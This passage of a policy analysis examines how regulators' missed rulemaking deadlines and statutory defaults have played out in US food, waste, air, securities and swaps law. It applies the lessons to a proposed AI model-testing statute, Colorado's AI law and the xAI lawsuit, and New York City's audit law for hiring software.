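The Food Safety Modernization Act of January 2011 required the FDA to write rules on subjects such as contamination in food factories, many of them within 18 months. The FDA missed those deadlines, and the Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, sued in August 2012. In *Center for Food Safety v. Hamburg* (2013), a federal judge in California ruled that the FDA had broken the law. The FDA had argued that the rules were too complex for the timetable. The judge accepted that badly considered rules would not make food safer, so she told the two sides to negotiate new dates.

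The parties could not agree, and in June 2013 the judge ordered the FDA to finish all the rules by 30 June 2015. A 2014 settlement moved the final dates to between August 2015 and May 2016. The FDA largely met them, publishing the first major rules in September 2015, 38 months after they were due. Food factories' duty to identify and control hazards had taken effect in July 2012, but the FDA had announced that it would enforce it only from dates set in the rules, so the duty had little practical force during the case. With the same delay, the Model Testing Act's rules would come out in month 50.

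The agency also still decides the content of the rule. In the Utah case, the Supreme Court wrote that a court has "no power to specify what the action must be". If the agency responds to an order with a weak rule, opponents need a second lawsuit to challenge it.

Suing is still worthwhile. Agencies meet nearly 80% of court deadlines, a far higher share than for deadlines set by Congress, according to R Street (2018). This may be partly because a court often sets its date after hearing how long the agency needs. Judges can also supervise progress and punish defiance. Wu cites research that found four instances of judges briefly jailing federal officials, though sanctions of any kind are very rare.

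The European Union has a similar remedy, the action for failure to act. A claimant must first call on the institution to act, and can go to court if the institution has not defined its position within two months. *Sweden v Commission* (T-521/14, 2015) concerned a regulation on biocides, which include disinfectants and pest-control products. The regulation generally barred active substances that disrupt hormones, and required the European Commission to adopt, by 13 December 2013, scientific criteria for identifying them. The Commission delayed the criteria to study their economic impact.

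The EU's General Court ruled for Sweden, finding that the Commission had a clear, precise and unconditional duty to adopt the criteria by that date and that nothing in the regulation required an impact assessment first. But the court could only declare that the Commission had failed to act. It could not write the criteria or set a new date. The Commission adopted them in September 2017, and they began to apply in June 2018, four and a half years after the original deadline.

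Until the Commission acted, the regulation required authorities to treat a substance as a hormone disruptor if it was a suspected cause of both cancer and reproductive harm. This fallback was crude because some substances disrupt hormones without meeting that test, but it gave the ban some effect while the case went on.

This remedy would be of limited use for the AI Act. Private companies and campaign groups usually cannot use it to demand a general rule. No one can use it against CEN and CENELEC, which are writing the Act's harmonised standards, because they are private organisations, not EU institutions.

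### Waste that nobody could bury

A statutory default takes effect without anyone having to sue. In 1984, Congress, which distrusted the EPA after scandals there, amended the hazardous-waste law and gave the agency at least 44 deadlines, as Mastrodimos notes. Congress wanted companies to treat dangerous waste before putting it in the ground, so it told the EPA to set treatment standards for one group of wastes after another. For each group, it specified what would happen if the EPA was late.

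| Wastes | Deadline | Default | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solvents and dioxins | November 1986 | Ban on land disposal | The EPA issued standards in time |
| Certain liquid and chlorinated wastes, on a list borrowed from California | July 1987 | Ban above concentrations in the statute | The EPA issued standards for some, and the ban took effect for others |
| First third of the remaining wastes | August 1988 | Disposal only under conditions | The EPA issued standards for some, and the conditions applied to the rest |
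| Second third | June 1989 | The same conditions | The same |
| Last third and any left over | May 1990 | Ban on land disposal | The EPA issued standards by the deadline |

Lawyers called the conditions a "soft hammer" and the ban a "hard hammer". Under the soft hammer, a company could use a landfill or waste pond if the site met strict design requirements, such as double liners, and the company certified that no practical treatment was available. The EPA left many wastes under these conditions for a year or more. It set standards for all of them before the ban was due to take effect in May 1990, but in most cases it gave companies three more months to comply.

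That pattern suggests the harsher default worked better, though the EPA had also had more time to study the last wastes. Under the ban, companies that might otherwise have lobbied for delay needed the standards, because without them they could not bury their waste at all. But in 1992 a federal appeals court struck down parts of the last standards that let companies dilute certain wastes instead of treating them properly.

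The 1984 amendments also contained a default that is a closer model for AI. Congress wanted rules for businesses that produce small amounts of hazardous waste, and it included a few temporary duties in case the EPA was late. The duties would have required these businesses to document each shipment and send it to an authorised site. The EPA issued its rules in March 1986, a week before the deadline, so the temporary duties never applied.

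### Permits for one factory at a time

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 ordered the EPA to set emission standards for more than 150 kinds of industrial polluter, in stages ending in November 2000. Under the default in section 112(j), if a standard was 18 months late, every major plant in that industry had to apply for a permit. The permitting authority, usually a state agency, then had to set the limit it thought the EPA would have set on time.

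The EPA missed the last deadline for dozens of industries, and the default took effect in May 2002. But the EPA had just changed the procedure so that plants would file only a brief form at first and could wait two more years before sending the detailed application a state needed to set a limit. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged this, and in 2003 the EPA adopted a shorter timetable tied to when it expected to finish each standard. It issued the last of the overdue standards in 2004, and most plants never needed an individual limit.

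The default applied again in 2007, when a federal court cancelled the standard for industrial boilers. North Carolina went ahead with individual limits for its boilers, while other states waited for the EPA to write a new standard.

This default kept pressure on the EPA, which had to deal with complaints from both industry and the states. But it also shows that an agency that controls the forms and procedures can weaken a default. Individual permits might suit AI because there are few frontier developers, but an agency that is late because it lacks specialists will also lack the specialists to judge each model.

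### Proposals that became law

The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 gave the FDA a year to propose rules on food labels and two years to finish them. If it had no final rules by 8 November 1992, its proposals would count as the final rules. The FDA published the final versions on 6 January 1993, after a dispute with the Department of Agriculture that the president settled. For about two months the proposals were legally final, but no company had to follow them because the new labelling duties could not begin before May 1993.

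The default had a more lasting effect on dietary supplements, for which Congress had moved the deadline to the end of 1993. By then the FDA had proposed but not finished a rule letting labels state that folic acid can reduce the risk of certain birth defects, so the proposal automatically became final for supplements. Ordinary foods could not carry the claim until the FDA completed a rule for them in 1996.

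Elizabeth Magill's case study, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, found that the default put food labelling at or near the top of the FDA's agenda. Magill judged that the agency had "substantially" met the deadline, an achievement for an agency that habitually missed deadlines. But the FDA had neglected other duties, left decisions to lower-level staff and arguably lacked the time to resolve some scientific questions.

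With this kind of default, the legislature doesn't have to write technical rules, and companies can see months in advance what may bind them. But the agency never has to answer the public's comments on a proposal that becomes final automatically, and the default has no effect if the agency hasn't proposed a rule. Of the 61 Dodd-Frank rules that were overdue in July 2016, more than half had no proposal.

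Congress has also penalized the agency itself. An appropriations act for 1988 withheld part of the budget of certain transport offices until they issued a rule. Such a penalty spares companies, but it does not protect the public while the rule is late, and it can slow an agency that is already short of staff.

Wu would instead reward punctual agencies. If an agency issued its rule by the deadline, courts would review the rule less strictly or not at all, so the agency could spend less time preparing for lawsuits. Wu searched federal appeals decisions and found only two out of 103 in which the court appeared to relax its review for this reason. Because courts would correct fewer bad rules under this approach, Wu recommends it only where speed matters most and the agency broadly shares the legislature's aims.

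### A default for the Model Testing Act

The Model Testing Act has no default, so its developers must guess what "adequately" means until month 26. The legislature could add the following:

*If the agency has not issued final rules by month 12, these terms apply from month 18 until six months after it issues them.*

1. *Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must test whether it can substantially help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or carry out a major cyberattack.*
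2. *An independent evaluator must repeat the tests. The developer must send both sets of results to the agency at least 30 days before release.*
3. *A developer that does this has met its duty to test adequately, unless it hid or falsified results.*
4. *If no independent evaluator can start within 60 days of a request, the developer may send its own full results instead.*
5. *For each further year without rules, the notice before release grows by 30 days, up to a maximum of 90.*
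6. *The agency must still issue the rules, and a court may still order it to.*

The developer with a release planned for month 20 would know in month 12 that these terms would apply. It would have until month 19 to run the tests, arrange the evaluation and send the results. When the rules arrived in month 26, it would have until month 32 to change its methods. The fourth term is based on the soft default for hazardous waste, so that a shortage of evaluators does not stop every release.

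The terms must also be clear enough to apply without the agency. The statute needs to define "independent", for example by limiting the share of an evaluator's income that comes from the developer. "Substantially help" will remain open to argument, though a developer would know which dangers to test for.

One objection is that the default punishes companies for the agency's lateness. That was plainly true of the land-disposal ban, which could take away a company's only means of disposal because the EPA had not finished its work. It is less true here, because developers already have a duty to test and could be fined for misjudging what it requires. The third term removes most of that risk. A developer that had already planned thorough tests might well prefer the default to the vague duty.

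But some unfairness remains. The developer would have to pay an evaluator and wait 30 days, though the agency's rules might turn out to require neither, and this would hurt a small developer more than a large one. The legislature could refund the evaluator's fee from public money whenever the agency was late, so that the government that caused the delay would bear that part of the cost. It could also set the default close to what careful developers already do, but then less careful developers would have to do little extra while the rules were late.

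The other objection is that anyone who prefers the default to the expected rules gains from delay. Which parties gain depends on what the default is, and they can try to slow the agency by lobbying it, submitting large numbers of comments or threatening to sue.

| Default if the rules are late | Who gains from delay |
| --- | --- |
| The duty to test lapses | Developers that do not want to test |
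| Nobody may release a new model | People who oppose new models, and companies whose existing models would face no new competitors |
| The six terms above | Developers that expect stricter rules, especially large ones that can easily afford an evaluator |

The first two defaults reward delay so much that some delay would be likely. The six terms reward it less, and the fifth makes delay steadily less attractive to developers by extending the notice period. However, each extension also gives opponents of new models more reason to stall, so the terms cap the period at 90 days. Large developers might still be content with a 90-day notice period if they expected the rules to let the agency block a release.

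The agency might prefer the default too. A new government that disliked the Act could leave the six terms in place and never write the rules, pointing out that developers were already testing. The sixth term lets an evaluator or a safety group sue if the delay harms it, but the lawsuit could take years. The legislature should therefore choose terms it could accept for a long time, and write them so that the agency cannot change them through its forms and procedures the way the EPA did in 2002.

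## When missing rules halt a market or a law

Congress wrote the land-disposal ban to threaten companies with a shutdown if the EPA was late. In July 2010, Congress stopped part of the bond market by accident, because the Dodd-Frank Act changed the law overnight while an older SEC rule stayed in place. A year later, regulators saw similar trouble coming in the swaps market and prevented it. Colorado's 2024 AI law never applied, and a court order now delays enforcement of its replacement until after the rules are final, although missing rules caused less of the state's trouble than that order suggests.

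### Bonds that needed a rating

An asset-backed security is a bond repaid from a pool of loans. A carmaker's finance company, for example, bundles thousands of car loans and sells investors the right to the borrowers' repayments. Investors look to credit-rating agencies such as Moody's to judge how safe each bond is.

Anyone selling such bonds to the public must file a registration statement with the SEC. If the statement includes an expert's opinion, the Securities Act of 1933 requires the expert's written consent, and investors can sue the expert if that part is misleading. For almost thirty years an SEC rule had exempted the recognised rating agencies. But the agencies had given top ratings to mortgage bonds that failed in the financial crisis, and Congress wanted them to face the same liability as other experts. Section 939G of Dodd-Frank cancelled the exemption without a transition period.

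The agencies responded by refusing consent. A company selling ordinary bonds could leave its rating out of the registration statement, but an issuer of asset-backed securities could not, because another SEC rule required it to disclose any minimum rating on which the sale depended. The issuer could not lawfully include that rating without an agency's consent, so new public issues of these securities stalled. Private sales to large investors, which need no registration statement, could continue.

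President Obama signed the Act on 21 July 2010. The next day, the SEC's staff sent Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's finance company, a no-action letter in which they said they would not recommend enforcement against issuers that left the ratings out. The letter was due to expire in January 2011, but in November 2010 the staff extended it indefinitely.

The staff could fix the problem quickly because they didn't need a new rule to set aside the disclosure requirement. Issuers then no longer needed the rating agencies' consent. But the ratings stayed out of the registration statements, so the agencies did not take on the liability that Congress had intended for them. Congress gave the SEC no time to amend its own rule, so the SEC was hardly late. It could have amended the rule with a few months' notice, although the agencies might still have refused consent.

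An AI statute could cause the same kind of stall. Suppose the Model Testing Act required an independent evaluator to sign a report before each release, and made evaluators liable for mistakes from the first day. If every evaluator declined to sign, no developer could lawfully release a model, however good its tests. The default proposed above for that Act includes an exception for this situation.

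### Swaps that might have become illegal

A swap is a contract to exchange payments. A company with a variable-rate loan might pay a bank a fixed amount and receive an amount that varies with interest rates. Before Dodd-Frank, banks and companies traded most swaps privately, under exemptions from a law that otherwise pushed such contracts onto exchanges. Dodd-Frank repealed the exemptions and put most of the market under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and a smaller share under the SEC.

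Congress had prepared for late rules. Under section 754, a provision that required a CFTC rule would take effect no sooner than 60 days after the agency published the final rule. The other provisions would take effect on 16 July 2011, 360 days after the Act became law.

This protected companies from duties that had no content yet, but it did not cover the repeal of the old exemptions, which needed no rule to take effect. After 16 July, a company losing money on a private swap could have argued that the contract was illegal and refused to pay. Other provisions also applied without a rule, but they used terms such as "swap dealer", and the agencies had not finished the further definitions that Congress had required.

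In June 2011 the CFTC proposed sorting the provisions into four groups, and on 14 July, two days before the deadline, it issued an order based on those groups.

| Group | Effect on 16 July 2011 without an order | What the CFTC did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provisions that required a rule | None until after the final rule | Nothing, because section 754 already delayed them |
| Provisions that applied by themselves but used terms still awaiting definition | Duties of uncertain scope | Granted a temporary exemption |
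| Repeals of the old exemptions | Doubt about whether private swaps were lawful | Granted a temporary exemption on roughly the old terms |
| Other provisions that applied by themselves | Ordinary duties | Let them apply |

The CFTC used its statutory power to grant exemptions, which change what the law requires. A no-action letter would not have been enough, because a bank's customer could still have argued in court that its swap was void. The SEC granted similar exemptions for its share of the market. For many of these contracts, it also temporarily suspended a provision that lets parties cancel agreements made in breach of securities law.

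The CFTC's exemptions did not cover fraud or manipulation, and they were to end by 31 December 2011. The agency extended them twice, to the end of 2012, partly because regulators did not finish defining "swap" until July 2012. The market kept working, but parts of the statute began to apply up to 17 months late. Each extension at least required the CFTC to make a new decision in public.

### Colorado's first AI law

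Colorado enacted SB 24-205 in May 2024. It was the first state law to regulate high-risk AI broadly, according to StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit*. The law covered decisions in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and insurance. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including both unequal treatment and unequal outcomes. Companies using the systems also had to run risk-management programmes, assess each system's impact and tell people when a system contributed to a decision about them.

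Governor Jared Polis signed the bill and immediately called for changes to it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Polis and the technology industry worried the law would hold back innovation. In August 2025 Polis called a special session of the legislature. Lawmakers could not agree on a rewrite, so they moved the law's effective date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026 to allow more time.

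Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had the power to write implementing rules. Almost two years after the law passed, his office had not begun writing them, according to National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

On 9 April 2026 xAI sued Weiser in federal court. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* summarises the complaint's six constitutional claims. xAI argued, among other things, that the law would violate the right to free speech by forcing developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that the law regulated companies in other states and that key provisions were too vague to give fair notice.

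The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, with a different emphasis. It argued that a law against unequal outcomes pushes companies to adjust their systems by race and sex, which would itself be discrimination. It also challenged an exemption for AI used to increase diversity. Bloomberg Government calls this the Trump administration's first court action against a state AI law.

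The same day, all three parties asked the court to pause the case. They said in their motion that the legislature might soon replace the law, so Weiser did not intend to write rules until the legislative session ended. He also did not intend to enforce the law, or any replacement, until the rulemaking had finished. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil rights group, told StateScoop that the delay would leave people exposed to documented harms and that it was "well past time" for the protections to take effect.

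### The order of 27 April

Three days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request. The two-page *Minute Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026) makes enforcement depend on a series of events that begins with the rules. Two of the four steps have no deadline. The last column uses invented dates to show how the sequence works.

| Step | Deadline in the order | Example |
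| --- | --- | --- |
| The attorney general adopts final rules | None | 15 December 2026 |
| xAI asks for a preliminary injunction | Within 28 days of the final rules | 12 January 2027 |
| The court rules on that request | None | 12 April 2027 |
| Protection from enforcement ends | 14 days after the ruling | 26 April 2027 |

The order covers SB 24-205 and any law replacing or amending it that the legislature enacted in the 2026 session. Weiser may not start an investigation or enforcement over violations that occur on or before the fourteenth day after the ruling. Because the protection depends on when the violation happened, the employer in the example that breaks the new law in February 2027 would not face a case over it in May, unless a court changed the order. If the court grants the injunction, enforcement could stay blocked for longer, at least against xAI.

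Reports disagree about whom the order protects. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) says the state would hold off enforcing the law "against xAI". NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law* quotes a Justice Department official who said Colorado had agreed not to enforce it against "ANY AI company".

The order's text supports the official. It bars Weiser from acting on "alleged violations" without limiting them to particular companies, so as worded it protects every company the law covers, including employers that merely use AI. The confusion may have arisen because the parties filed two versions of the joint motion on 24 April. The judge granted the revised version and dismissed the original as moot.

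Under the order, the 28-day deadline runs from "final adoption of rulemaking implementing" the old law or its replacement, so it starts only when the rules are final. Bloomberg Government also read the deadline as running from either final rules or the passage of a replacement law. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, so on that reading xAI's motion would have been due by 11 June. The docket is consistent with counting from the rules, since by 16 November xAI had filed no motion and the court had taken no action over it.

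The order probably covers the new law, since everyone involved was expecting this replacement and the order would make little sense without it. But a literal reading could exclude it, because the order covers replacements "enacted during this legislative session", and the session was due to end on 13 May, the day before Polis signed.

Both sides had agreed to the pause, and the judge's order gives ordinary reasons for it, such as saving the cost of litigation. The judge did not find the law unconstitutional or even doubtful. The order also states that a pause "does not negatively impact nonparties". That is hard to accept, because the nonparties include the job applicants and tenants the law was meant to protect. In April, though, they stood to lose only a law that the legislature was about to replace. They lose more from January 2027, when the replacement applies but the attorney general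 still cannot enforce it.

The order also does not address what happens if xAI never files its motion. It requires xAI to file within 28 days, but its protection ends only after the court rules on that motion. If xAI missed the deadline, Weiser or his successor would have to ask the court to lift the order.

### The replacement

Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026, and both chambers had passed it by 9 May, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. It focuses on telling people about "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that processes personal data and produces output, such as a score or ranking, that helps make a decision about a person.

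A company that uses such technology in an important decision must give clear notice and keep records for at least three years. If the decision goes against the person, the company has 30 days to explain it in plain language, including the software's role. The person can then ask the company to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, where commercially reasonable. The law applies to non-profits and, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*, has no exemption for small companies.

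These duties apply from 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt certain rules before that date. The start date does not appear to depend on the rules, although Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* describes it as conditional on the attorney general finishing them in time. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives the start date and the deadline for the rules without making one depend on the other, and Proskauer's summary of the bill has the duties "beginning" on 1 January, with no condition attached. If the rules were late, the duties would therefore be in force with no official explanation.

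According to the *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) from the Colorado Department of Law, the attorney general's office, the legislature required rules on only two subjects: the explanation after an adverse decision, and people's rights to correction and human review. Other rules are optional, including any on the phrase "materially influences". The law covers software only if its output "materially influences" a decision. Under the statute's definition, the output must be more than a "de minimis", or trivial, factor and must affect the outcome.

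### Two drafts and a hearing

The Colorado Department of Law published its first draft on 11 August 2026, along with draft rules for a separate state law on chatbots. It had not decided how to define a trivial factor, so its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards and asked the public to choose.

Under the first standard, a factor is trivial only if its effect on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second, it can be trivial if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role. Suppose recruitment software scores an applicant 60 out of 100. A manager looks at the score, interviews the applicant, calls two former employers and rejects the applicant mainly because of what those employers say. The law probably applies under the first standard but not under the second, in which case the company would not have to explain the software's role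 to the applicant.

Under both standards, a score is presumed to count if it concerns the applicant, the manager saw it and the decision was consistent with it. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence. Under the first standard, for example, the employer could show that the manager recorded an independent judgment before seeing the score.

The department promised to publish any revised draft by 23 September. The revised draft is dated 6 October, which left 20 days before comments closed. It adopted the second standard and kept both the presumption and the rules' effective date of 1 January 2027.

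Businesses had asked for more time. The department replied in its covering letter that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" and use discretion while companies were still coming into compliance. Crenshaw (2026) responded for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw objected that the promise is not binding, that the letter does not define such violations or give examples, and that the final rules will come out only shortly before they apply.

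The objection is stronger than Crenshaw made it. Colorado limits its attorney general to two consecutive terms, and Weiser's second ends in January 2027, within weeks of the law taking effect. The April order already bars enforcement over any violation in the law's early months, so the promise adds almost nothing until that protection ends, and by then someone else will be attorney general. The order should bind the successor, because xAI is suing Weiser in his official capacity.

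The Chamber asked the department to start duties under the rules no earlier than twelve months after the final version, provide a grace period, or phase the duties in. If the department lacked the power to do this, the Chamber wanted the enforcement promise written into the rules, with a chance to cure violations. The department can delay its own rules but probably not the statute, so the first request would in effect create a rulemaking gap, with the statutory duties applying in January and the rules explaining them not taking effect for another year. Companies might still prefer a gap if they found the rules more burdensome than the statute, and Crenshaw argued that several were. One would make companies name their data sources, including individual data brokers, where the statute mentions only "types, categories, and sources".

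The Chamber also criticised the presumption for confusing correlation with causation. The presumption applies even when a manager reaches the same answer as the software for independent reasons, which will happen more often as the software becomes more accurate. That is a fair description of the draft, but the presumption only determines who must produce evidence, and the employer is the one that knows how its manager reached the decision.

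Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained at the public hearing on 26 October about the short time to comply. Consumer groups wanted stronger rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, filed joint comments that day with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which campaigns on children and technology. They welcomed the draft as a step forward but warned that companies could use parts of it to evade responsibility. EPIC's lawyer, Kara Williams, likewise told the hearing that many of the rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility". The move to the second standard partly supports this complaint, because an employer can now take its software outside the law by showing that a manager gave much more weight to other information.

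The attorney general had apparently not adopted final rules by 20 November. Zweifel-Keegan's article of that date calls California's competing regulations "finalized" but explains Colorado's requirements from the statute. BillTrack50's *Colorado Regulatory Process* explains that Colorado rules normally take effect 20 days after publication in the state's official register. The department would therefore have to publish its rules by 12 December for them to apply on 1 January. It could adopt them later in December and still meet the statutory deadline, but companies would then start the year with binding duties before the rules were in force.

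### How much the missing rules explain

To help separate the causes in Colorado, the table shows what would probably have happened if Weiser had finished a good set of rules in 2025.

| Event | Main cause | Would finished rules have prevented it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Postponement to June 2026 | The governor and industry wanted a narrower law, and legislators could not agree on one | Probably not |
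| xAI's lawsuit | Constitutional objections to the law's duties | Probably not, though the vagueness claim would have been weaker |
| The Justice Department's intervention | Federal opposition to state AI laws and to diversity measures | No |
| Replacement by SB 26-189 | The same wish for a narrower law | Probably not |
| The halt to enforcement of the new law | An agreed order that waits for rules and then for a ruling | Partly, because new rules would still have been necessary |

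The rules were missing partly because of politics. Weiser told the court that his office was holding off on writing them because the legislature might replace the law. That was a sensible use of its staff, since rules on impact assessments would have been worthless two weeks later. That reason doesn't explain why the office had not started in 2024 or 2025, although the governor was already asking for changes then.

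The rules arguably mattered more than this. Companies that cannot tell what a duty requires will assume it is expensive and lobby accordingly. Early rules might have shown small employers that an impact assessment could be short, or limited the law to fewer kinds of software, and some of the opposition might have faded. But rules could not have removed the assessments or the duty of reasonable care, which opponents wanted the legislature to drop. Nor could they have answered the Justice Department's objection to the law's treatment of unequal outcomes.

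The rush before January 2027 has a simpler cause. The new law gave the attorney general seven and a half months to write the rules, less than an average federal rulemaking takes. The department produced a full draft in under three months and a revision less than two months later. Even if it finishes in December, which would be unusually fast, companies will have only days or weeks to prepare. The legislature could have avoided this by making the rules due six months before the duties began.

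Colorado's halt on enforcement is the clearest case of missing rules holding back a law, and it resulted from the terms of the parties' agreement. The halt continues unless the attorney general finishes the rules, xAI files its motion and a judge decides it, whereas the CFTC's exemptions for swaps expired on a set date unless the agency extended them. An attorney general who disliked the Colorado law could keep it unenforced by leaving the rules unfinished, although someone could sue over the missed deadline. The parties could have prevented this by ending the pause on a fixed date, whether or not the rules were ready.

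## When duties are met on paper only

In Colorado, unfinished rules became a reason to hold off enforcement. New York City finished the rules for its law on hiring software about three months after the duty took effect, but very few employers have published anything under the law.

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores CVs or ranks applicants. An employer may use such a tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, though the law doesn't make clear whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant.

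The audit compares groups by race and sex. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's "impact ratio" is their selection rate divided by the men's, 40%/50%, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies with it by publishing the figure, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. The city was relying on publicity to steer applicants away from biased software and to move employers towards fairer products.

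### How the definition narrowed

The duty took effect on 1 January 2023. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had published draft rules in September 2022 and a revised draft that December, but it did not issue the final rules until April 2023. It postponed enforcement twice, finally to 5 July 2023. The duty therefore applied for a little over three months without final rules and for six months without enforcement.

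The statute covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the final rules, software does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. The first draft also covered using the output to "modify" such a conclusion, but the department dropped that word.

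Suppose three employers buy the same product, and each interviews every applicant before deciding.

| Employer | Weight of interview | Weight of software score | Weight of references | Covered by the rules? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 40% | 30% | Yes |
| B | 40% | 35% | 25% | No |
| C | One third | One third | One third | No |

On an ordinary reading of the statute, the score substantially assists all three. Few employers assign percentages like these, so in practice the answer depends on how an employer describes its own decisions. (If employer B used the score alone to decide whom to interview, the rules would cover that step.)

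Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, traced part of this narrowing to lobbying. They read the 46 public comments from the last round of consultation, in January 2023. Civil society groups frequently asked the department to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the department did. Groves and colleagues also interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023, most of whom provided audits or related services. Those who knew how the law was drafted described efforts by software vendors and large employers to weaken the definition, and one interviewee said it "creates huge loopholes". Auditors sell more audits under a broad law, so they had an interest in saying this, but employers' own replies to a later survey support their account.

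### Searching for the audits

Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported that a trade publication had found audit results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. The first systematic search came that autumn, when 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers for Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). They checked the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list of companies that hired Cornell graduates or offered leading internships.

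The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The true number of notices was probably higher, because the students did not submit applications and so could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also overrepresented professional jobs.

The students found no audit for about 95% of these employers, but Wright and colleagues explain why the search cannot show how many of them broke the law. An employer without a visible audit might not use such software, or might use it in a way the rules do not cover. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit that it chose not to publish or that the students failed to find. Only some of these employers are breaking the law, and the public cannot tell which, a situation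 the researchers call "null compliance".

They also emailed the employers to ask whether they had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The 26 may not be typical, and some of the 23 may use no hiring software. Still, the replies suggest that many employers treat the law as not applying to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not really cover its software.

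Later searches found more audits, but not many. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, including some software vendors that had no duty to publish. The reports contained 116 separate audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs.

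The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Gerchick and colleagues contrast this with an industry estimate that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. That comparison exaggerates the shortfall, since such software may only store applications, and not every Fortune 500 company hires in New York. But the researchers could also find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year for a tool still in use.

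### What the audits measured

Even a published audit may reveal little about the employer that posted it. Vendors can pool data from many customers, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from that employer. Some audits used invented test data, including one that generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used a tool, but the researchers could not find that date in 86% of the audits.

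Missing information about applicants is a more serious problem. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Where an audit gave the number of unknown applicants, the researchers calculated how far they could change the results. In the worst case, where all of them belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

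For software that gives scores, the rules require auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score. Few employers use the median as their cutoff. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it. The audit reports a ratio of 1.0. The employer then interviews only the ten highest scorers, eight men and two women. The interview rates are 8% and 2%, a ratio of 0.25, which the employer does not have to publish.

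Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, since an unfavourable audit could become evidence in a discrimination case. In the 2023 sample, only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, whereas auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Published results later became less flattering, or at least more varied: Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. (An audit contains many ratios, so this is compatible with most individual ratios being above it.)

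Wright and colleagues calculate that breaking Local Law 144 costs at most $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day at the top rate, and note that discrimination suits can cost much more. But the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid less, $365,000, to settle the first federal case about biased hiring software in 2023. An employer that sees a 1% chance of the city enforcing the law would expect to pay at most $5,475 a year in fines, which gives it little reason to publish evidence against itself.

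### An agency that waited for complaints

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the audit, reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

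The department mostly waited for complaints and received very few. When the state's auditors called the city's public hotline to report problems with hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants would struggle to complain even with a working hotline, because they seldom know what software an employer uses or how much it affects the hiring decision.

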